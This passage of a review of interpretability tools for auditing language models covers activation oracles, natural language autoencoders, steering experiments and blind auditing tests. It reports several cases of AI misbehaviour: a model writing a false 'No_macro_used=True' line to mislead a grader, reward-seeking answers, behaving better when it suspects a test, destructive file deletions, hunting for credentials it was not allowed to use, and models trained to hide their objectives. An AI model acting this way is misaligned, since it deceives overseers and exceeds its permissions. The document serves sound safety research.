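where $a_i(h)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ fires and $d_i$ is its fixed list. The trouble was that many neurons fired for unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Measurements from 2023 were discouraging. When Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, the median neuron got 0. A project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable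 by its most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. A neuron's firing can be positive or negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often grew out of the main one. For example, during training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

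The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak firing. Cammarata acknowledges this and says he kept the number because early readers felt lost without one.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), reports firmer measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised "expert" blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. From the description alone, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because a description that just said "American geography" would do well on a neuron for Colorado, and an auditor might need to know that it was Colorado. In a harder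 test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted firing strengths predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

Other groups have reached compatible results with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the activations. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts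 at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, to read what a neuron adds. Researchers build the lens by averaging, over many positions in many texts, how a small change at one layer would affect the model's later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the groups of activations that give poor readings.

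Even if each neuron is readable, an auditor may have too many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the Goodfire work, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. It is also unknown whether the techniques carry over to companies' unpublished designs, though testingthewaters (2026), who raises this problem in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of the work to do so.

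A probe is probably better when an auditor has labelled examples, but neurons are a decent substitute without them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

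Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems with more direct practical value, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year. If Cammarata is right, both teams turned away from reverse-engineering shortly before it began to look much easier. They could still have chosen well, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't by itself explain why thousands of them together produced a reply in Russian.

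### Activation oracles

With an activation oracle, an auditor can simply ask. The oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the auditor records an activation $v$ from the model under study and writes a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder and a question, such as "What is the user's first language?" Early in the oracle's own computation, the software adds the recorded activation at the placeholder's position:

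$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's activation at that position before the addition. Scaling makes the added vector the same size as $h$, so that activations from different layers have comparable sizes. The oracle then answers as it would any other prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about a model's instructions, such as whether its developer had told it to talk like a pirate. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it had to give the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. Examples of this last kind can be made from any text without labelling. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 processor-hours, which is little computing time for a model of that size.

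The oracles could answer questions very different from those they were trained on. In one test, researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of a small model to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that read internals did so just 4% of the time.

An oracle's wrong answers can sound as convincing as its correct ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and asked one about a model's reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks. It answered with a made-up story about a brand name that users had chosen to be memorable. Simple changes of wording also raised or lowered the oracles' scores by up to 10%. The researchers trained the oracles on only one narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

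An auditor's question can suggest its own answer. If the auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes simply because that is plausible. One sensible check is to ask the same question about activations from an unrelated conversation. If the oracle still answers yes, that suggests its answers depend on the question's wording rather than on the activations.

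### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder produces a description without any question. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Researchers train the pair to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the original and the recovered version:

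$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\,\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. If the text leaves out something that affects the activation a good deal, the reconstruction is poor and the verbaliser gets a lower reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues express the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h-\bar h\|^2\,\right]}$$

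with $\bar h$ the average activation. A pair that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect recovery would score 1. The researchers first fine-tuned both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of the variation is therefore still missing from the descriptions, and a small part of an activation could matter a great deal to what the model does.

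The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code, with the information hidden in word order or odd phrasing. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely on what the descriptions mean. The starting summaries probably helped keep the text readable, because in early runs without them some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as the score improved.

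#### Why the model answered in Russian

The descriptions explained the Russian replies. Well before the model wrote any Russian, they showed it representing the user as someone whose real first language was Russian. One conversation contained an obvious clue, the word "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers found the same pattern in conversations that had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other.

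Something in the model's training must have taught it to search English text so readily for signs of a foreign speaker. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. This is about as strong as confirmation gets in this field, because anyone could inspect the faulty data, whatever they thought of the tool that led to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought of the right question to ask an oracle.

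#### Invented details

The descriptions also contain many falsehoods. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrongly described it as referring to a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most errors, like this one, got a detail wrong but stayed close to the subject. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and distrust single statements.

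In the arithmetic case, for example, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch between 491 and 492, and had not been planning to deceive anyone.

These rules of thumb all come from claims that can be checked against the passage. They may well apply to descriptions of what a model suspects or intends, which can't be checked this way, but nobody has shown that they do. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may draw its own conclusions from an activation and report them as part of the activation's contents, a risk that probes hardly have.

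The descriptions also depend on which layer the autoencoder is trained on. For the test model that exploited its scoring system, an autoencoder trained just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned the exploitation, while autoencoders trained two thirds of the way up produced descriptions that mentioned only individual habits.

#### Cost

For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Running the trained verbaliser also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider this impractical for much longer conversations. Audits often involve longer conversations, so the auditor has to decide which parts to read.

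### Measuring evaluation awareness that a model does not state

Models can recognize from clues that they are being tested. Auditors call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. However, the natural language autoencoder's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

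To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each token. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test. If even one did, the researchers counted the whole conversation as one in which the model was aware of being tested. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model 97% of the time.

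To measure how often the method flags ordinary use, the auditors ran it on 50 real coding sessions. It flagged 2 of them (4%), both conversations about designing tests, so the auditors treated any rate above 5% as a sign of awareness of being tested. Of the 16 evaluations they examined, 10 exceeded that threshold, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test.

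The 5% line is somewhat uncertain, because with 2 flags in 50 sessions, the true rate in ordinary coding could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a 6% flag rate is therefore hard to distinguish from normal use, though one with a 60% rate would be easy to distinguish.

Nobody can directly observe what a model takes its situation to be, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when it should. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. In one, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had run a sample in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. It also rose and fell as expected when they steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test.

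This shows that the measure goes up and down with awareness, but not how much awareness a given score represents. The number depends heavily on the decision to sample 50 tokens. If each token has a chance $q$ of producing a flagged description, and the tokens are independent, then the chance of flagging a conversation from $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 0.1%, sampling 50 tokens flags about 5% of conversations and sampling 500 flags about 39%, even though the model is the same. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean the model treats one conversation in five as a test. The scores are useful for comparing evaluations, or versions of the same evaluation, measured in the same way.

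The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model mentioned a test in its own words, which should be impossible for a good measure of total awareness. The responses were thousands of tokens long and the relevant remark took up only a few, so a random sample of 50 tokens would usually miss it. Even descriptions of the tokens right beside such remarks didn't mention a test.

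Some of the flagged descriptions seem fairly harmless. For a well-known set of programming problems, the descriptions sometimes included the benchmark's name. This suggests that the model's internals represented the problem as a test question, but not necessarily that they represented someone checking for cheating.

### Readings of internals in system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with its major models, describing their abilities, tests and risks. These cards now include findings from the models' internals. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, is an early example. *Overview*, an outside summary of that card, reports that in about 29% of the conversations in Anthropic's behavioural audit, the model internally represented the possibility that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. Other analyses of its internals linked positive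 emotions to more impulsive actions and negative emotions to more caution.

The best example from that card concerns a programming task whose instructions forbade macros, which are short stand-ins for longer pieces of code. The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its script saying "No_macro_used=True". Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder referred to somebody grading the task and presented the line as a way to mislead that grader. The model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false line without special tools, but might have attributed it to confusion rather than to the motive the descriptions suggest.

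Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later set up a simpler case with Claude Opus 4.6, in which they knew what information the model had. They asked it for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code indicating that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions. The result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public service.

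By the autumn, Anthropic was scoring whole audits in this way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each conversation, and a judge then scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages aren't comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted conversations where the model merely considered the possibility that it was being evaluated.

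Such findings don't yet seem to influence Anthropic's overall judgements much. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. People learned about these incidents from the models' behaviour.

The 43% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic reports that awareness of a test shaped the model's choices but gives little or no estimate of how, or by how much. This is cheema's main complaint. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual to make a good impression, so the audit would make it look safer than it is. It could also look worse than it is if it decides that nothing in the scenario is real and does things it would never do to an actual person. Reading the activations more accurately wouldn't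 show which of these is happening. To find out, auditors would have to change what the model represents about its situation and see whether it then acts differently.

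## What does switching off or amplifying part of a model show?

Reading a model's activations can show that it represents a test while it behaves well, but not that it behaves well because of the test. In the case of the forbidden macro, descriptions of the activations referred to a grader, but Anthropic did not check whether that representation affected what the model wrote. If an auditor changes only the activations, any change in the output is caused by the intervention, though not necessarily by the concept the auditor meant to change.

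### Removing and adding a direction

A harmless concept such as "this text is in French" is enough to explain the method. Researchers run a model on a few hundred French articles and on English translations of the same articles, average the activations for each language, and subtract the English average from the French one. Rescaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $r$ that points from English towards French. To ablate this direction from an activation $h$, they compute

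$$h' = h - (h\cdot r)\,r$$

The product $h\cdot r$ is the amount of "French" in the activation, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount. Three numbers will do for an example. With $h = (2, 1, 2)$ and $r = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, the product is $0 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, so

$$h' = (2, 1, 2) - 2.2\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, -0.32, 0.24)$$

The new activation has no component along the French direction $r$, since $-0.32\times 0.6 + 0.24\times 0.8 = 0$, and the components at right angles to $r$ are unchanged. Suppose the model was halfway through a French article. If it now switches to English, it needed this direction to stay in French. If it continues in French, the direction may have been a by-product that the model never used, or the model may have another way of keeping track of the language.

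Steering adds a vector instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the chosen vector and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it acts. Adding $r$ while the model processes an English article tests whether the direction is enough to produce French, not whether it is necessary.

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the concept by subtracting a fixed amount, whereas ablation removes however much is present. With $v = r$ and $\alpha = -2.2$, steering gives the same answer as the ablation above. But if another token contains only 0.3 of French, ablation would take it to zero, while the same steering takes it to −1.9, which may be lower than the value for any English sentence. The tests in Anthropic's system cards that "inhibit" a representation use negative steering.

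Both operations have uses besides auditing. Ablating a direction can remove a model's refusals. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic at first planned to steer Claude Fable 5 on some requests without telling the user.

### Changing a rhyme and a reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to check their natural language autoencoder's descriptions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. This suggests the model was planning its rhyme, although the word "carrot" might have led to the mention of a rabbit without any planning.

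The researchers therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor, which turns descriptions back into activations, gave them one activation for the original text and one for the edited text. They took the difference $\Delta$ and added it at the line break only:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The model's representation at the line break affects the rhyme, but the edit did not give the model a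 fully coherent new plan.

The researchers themselves raise the obvious objection that the vector might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not there is a plan, because the edited description contains that word.

Their second experiment is harder to explain as one word becoming more likely, because the edit contained no hint of any particular answer. It used the random-number task, in which the model nearly always gives a rewarded even number although the user asks for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, where the model strongly represented the reward. They averaged the resulting vector over five descriptions, added it at that token only, and repeated the procedure ten times. The model gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number, so the steering had not simply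 disrupted the model.

Comparing the edit with a random vector rules out general disruption but not every alternative explanation. A vector for "penalty" could make the model more obedient to the user in general, and obeying the user here means giving an odd number. Researchers could test this by rewarding something irrelevant, such as a short answer, and making the same edit. The setting is also fragile, but a test that didn't involve activations gives some independent support. When the researchers raised the reward stated in the instructions, even answers became more common.

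### Suppressing the idea of a test

If a model behaves well partly because it suspects it is being tested, weakening that suspicion should make it behave worse. Anthropic has run this experiment on several Claude models. The results partly address cheema's complaint that awareness scores alone do not show in which direction awareness changes a model's behaviour.

Anthropic built three vectors for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, each from pairs of contrasting prompts. The first contrasted an agent that recognises a test with one that doesn't, the second contrasted monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that behaves the same. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer during the usual behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model in many scenarios and a judge scores what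 it does. They used a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. This was about the highest strength they could use without producing strange output.

The control experiments subtracted vectors built from sentence pairs unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

Suppressing the test-related vectors made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in helping people with harmful requests, with a smaller one in following harmful instructions from a developer. Scores for deceiving users also rose a little, but only because the judge marked many conversations slightly higher, and none scored above 4 out of 10 even with steering. Power-seeking and self-preservation barely changed. The control vectors had weaker effects or no statistically significant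 ones. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

The same experiment on Opus 4.6 had given a similar result, with modest increases in cooperation with misuse. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than it appeared in the audit. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also suspect a test when a real person made the request, and the audit would be roughly right.

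Anthropic's June 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5 bear on the second possibility. The researchers used five control vectors and 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned tests in them. They kept the vectors for monitoring and for behaving differently when observed, and replaced the other with one that contrasted "undergoing testing" with "having a conversation". In the conversations that steering changed most, the model often noted in its written reasoning what was wrong with a request, then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test contributes more to acting on a concern than to noticing it. If so, the model can recognise misuse without suspecting a test, which makes the less comfortable reading of the audits more likely.

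However, the controls make this experiment's results harder to interpret. Only the vector for behaving differently when observed clearly both reduced mentions of tests and increased misbehaviour. The monitoring vector increased misbehaviour but did not significantly reduce mentions of tests, and the conversation vector had no more effect on either than the controls did. Compared with the strongest test-related vector, the control vectors had "comparable or smaller" effects on misbehaviour. If subtracting the difference between two sentences about trains can have a comparable effect, much of the increase may come from disturbing the model, regardless of what the vector represents.

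An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model helps with misuse in 5% of 200 scenarios normally, in 12% with a test-related vector suppressed and in 10% with a control vector suppressed. The effect of the vector's content is then the difference between the last two figures, or 2 percentage points rather than 7. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is

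$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{200}+\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points, so the experiment could not distinguish the effect from zero.

The three models therefore provide fairly good evidence that Claude does not start scheming when it suspects a test less, at least as far as steering can reduce that suspicion. Mythos 5's rates of power-seeking, self-preservation, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons stayed low with every steering vector. There is weaker evidence, mainly from the earlier two models, that suspicion of a test makes audit results look somewhat better than they should.

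Auditors also need to know whether steering removed the model's suspicion or only stopped the model from mentioning it. thezvi reports that for Opus 4.6, steering had much less effect on unstated awareness than on stated awareness, in at least some conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used their autoencoder to re-examine that model's nine safety evaluations. Six showed almost no awareness of either kind to begin with. In the other three, both kinds fell steadily as the researchers increased the suppression, as an auditor would hope.

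#### Graders in training

Anthropic ran a related test on a different version of Mythos 5, suppressing the idea that somebody would grade the model's code. Three habits in how the model presented its work became less common: labelling minor decisions as judgement calls, advertising its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the user's instructions. The code itself stayed much the same, but the model earned less reward in those training tasks. The vector aimed most specifically at pleasing a grader caused the largest drop.

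The researchers also rewrote some training prompts to look more like ordinary use. This also made the habits less common, but measured awareness of graders fell only modestly, so some other feature of the training prompts must encourage the habits too. An auditor who ran only the suppression test could have concluded that awareness of graders was the whole explanation.

### Calm models and deleted files

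Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took unauthorised destructive actions during coding work, such as deleting files, overwriting another developer's work, or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. Anthropic collected real examples from its staff's sessions, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering.

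The researchers tested many vectors. They made each emotion vector from the model's activations on stories about characters who felt that emotion. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vector made destructive actions more common, while adding "frustration" or "paranoia" made them less common. Vectors for careful personalities, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", also reduced them. These effects seem to depend on whether the model reasons before acting. Calm vectors reduced this written reasoning, which usually led the model to identify the risk.

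Anthropic did not expect this result, and anyone who tries enough vectors will find some that appear to work by chance. If 100 useless vectors each have a 5% chance of passing a significance test, about five will pass. But the researchers also looked at sessions without steering, and compared the steps before a destructive action with the steps before a harmless pause for thought. Vectors for positive emotions were more active before the destructive actions, and those for negative emotions and carefulness were less active. A vector that passed by chance would be unlikely to show the same pattern without steering, so this comparison makes the finding more believable.

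The experiment measured one kind of mistake, in situations researchers selected because the model made that mistake in them. It therefore does not show that developers should make their models anxious.

### How interventions mislead

#### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can produce an activation that no text would produce, and the model's response to it may reveal little about the model's ordinary behaviour. Adding a perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the activation turns the activation by about 6 degrees. If the vector is half as long as the activation, as in the rhyme experiment, the turn is about 27 degrees. Small additions at many layers can also build up to a large change, because each layer adds its result to what came before. In a model with 80 layers, adding 0.1 in the same direction at every layer would total 8 if nothing counteracted it.

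Random vectors of the same size are the standard control for this. Auditors can also check that the output is still coherent and use the lowest strength that has an effect. Anthropic used a strength of 0.01 for Mythos 5, a tenth of what it used for Mythos Preview, to keep any loss of quality negligible.

Ablation has the same problem in a milder form, because zero may not be a normal value. Suppose English text typically contains 0.5 of the French direction. Auditors can then set the component to that value instead:

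$$h' = h - (h\cdot r)\,r + 0.5\,r$$

In the earlier example this gives $(2, -0.02, 0.64)$, which is closer to what the model would compute for an English article.

#### Other components that compensate

Ablating a component can also have no effect even when the component matters. If two parts of a model each add 2 to the French direction, and the model writes French whenever the total exceeds 1, then removing either part leaves a total of 2 and the model still writes French. An auditor who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither did anything. In a real model, a later component may also compensate for the removed part by becoming more active.

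The remedy is to ablate the suspected components together, and to ablate the direction at every layer so that later layers cannot restore it. A probe on the later activations can then confirm that the concept is gone. Comparing the later components with and without the ablation shows whether any of them now performs the function of the ablated ones.

The rhyme experiment shows how an intervention can fail without revealing much about the model. Besides adding the difference between the two activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing the original activation with the one for the mouse. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. For Haiku, they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several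 tokens. If the researchers had tried only the replacement in Opus 4.6, they might have concluded that the model wasn't planning.

#### One direction with several functions

A vector can pick up a confound just as a probe can. If most of the French articles were about Paris, an auditor could rebuild the vector from French and English texts about cooking and check whether ablating it also damages the model's knowledge of French geography.

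Aranguri and Bloom found that Anthropic's vector for testing as opposed to conversation may change how conversational and friendly the model is, as well as its awareness of being tested. Anthropic saw the same in some of its own experiments. A friendlier model might well agree to more harmful requests whether or not it suspected a test. To address this, Anthropic compares several awareness vectors built in different ways, assuming that they don't all share the same side effect.

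The vectors may also miss part of a model's suspicion that it is being tested, so suppressing them could leave that part untouched. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic used the three vectors from the Mythos 5 test as probes, and they could not tell real coding sessions from audit scenarios adapted from them. The model did somewhat better when researchers asked it afterwards how likely each was to be a test.

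#### Effects that reverse with strength

In one session, Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials to sign it. It told the user this, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched files and the memory of a running program for credentials it was not supposed to have. A sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search.

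Anthropic found that moderately amplifying this feature made the search less likely, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Suppressing the feature also made the search less likely, because the model never considered looking in memory and tried ordinary methods instead. In some other situations, a moderate boost increased the bad behaviour and a stronger one reduced it, well before the output became incoherent.

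Anthropic explains this by saying that the feature represents both the action and the idea that the action is wrong, so amplifying it slightly draws the model's attention to the action, while amplifying it strongly triggers a refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature support this explanation, since all were negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. That is well above the 0.014 or so typical of two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions, but it leaves most of the feature unexplained.

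An auditor who had only amplified the feature would have concluded that it prevents the search, and one who had only suppressed it would have concluded that it causes the search. Subtracting one result from the other, as Anthropic did to summarise the emotion experiment, could make the feature appear to have no effect. Auditors can guard against these errors by testing a range of strengths in both directions and reading the outputs, since a refusal and an ordinary solution both count as "no search" in a table.

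These curves can also change as training continues. When Anthropic's researchers investigated why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common late in Mythos Preview's training, they found that a feature's effect often differed between versions of the model. An auditor who has established what a feature does in one checkpoint has to test it again in the next.

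## Does access to internals help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Access to internals has helped auditors in some blind tests, but auditors who tried enough varied prompts have usually done as well or better without it. In a blind test, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model, and other people or an AI agent look for it without knowing what it is. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can check whether a tool led the auditors to it or only supplied a plausible story, which is seldom possible in a real audit.

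### Four teams and one flawed model

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports an early blind test on the model that put chocolate in recipes. Developers commonly train a chatbot using a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judges by scoring the chatbot's answers. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving any recipe with chocolate a high score. They used invented documents to teach a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model exploited the other five as well. The 52 habits have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the model was pursuing high scores. They also trained it never to admit this.

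Four teams investigated the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. After some open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 habits and had to explain its cause and list the other habits with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. They could then read the full list of habits there or ask the model for it.

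The fourth team, the only one without the training data, failed, and Anthropic considers access to that data crucial. The teams also had different amounts of access to the model itself, so the failure doesn't show how much access to the internals contributed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams.

The fastest team finished in 90 minutes, with one researcher using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. When Anthropic used the same sentence to search the training data for text with a similar meaning, it found the documents that revealed the behaviour just as well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems with unintended behaviour,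 so the topic alone may have activated the feature, regardless of what the model represented about itself.

The autoencoder did have an advantage in explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette, which is a harder question. A search for text similar to the recipe finds only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and the researchers switched these on and off to establish that the features helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is the study's best evidence that access to internals is useful, though the researchers already knew the answer when they collected the evidence.

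Some unusual kinds of questioning also worked. When the researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation, the user's lines sometimes included questions about the motive that the model would not reveal as the assistant. The researchers had trained the model to hide the motive when it wrote as the assistant, but the training had not covered the user's lines.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

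Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of people and 56 flawed models instead of one. They planted a behaviour in each model using either example conversations or invented documents about a model that behaves that way, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to it. Combining these methods gave four models for each of 14 behaviours. Before the training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. The more effective method of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

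The agent talks to a model, keeps a research log and submits up to ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set. One set allowed only ordinary conversation.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. It was good at finding habits that affect nearly every reply, such as flattery, but bad at finding those that depend on context, such as a secret loyalty. With each of the two best sets of tools, it succeeded more than 50% of the time, and neither set used internals. In both, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts, and the software ran the flawed model on all of them and gave the agent the results. With one tool, the flawed model wrote messages as if it were the user, and with the other, it continued pieces of plain text.

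The white-box tools were steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which turns activations from a model's intermediate layers into guesses about the next token. Activation oracles did best, beating plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but only among the models that were easiest to audit. Those models had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confession.

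These percentages date from March 2026. The researchers later found that faulty training data had taught some of the models to write an imaginary user's reply after their own. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments, and the automated prompting tools still performed best.

#### Two behaviours that conversation missed

Some of the AuditBench models are sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to particular laws. The agent never discovered this through conversation alone, even in an easy-to-audit version of the model. When given a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of governments, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 3 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 5 runs with steering, 14 with activation oracles, and 16 with the tool that has the model write users' messages.

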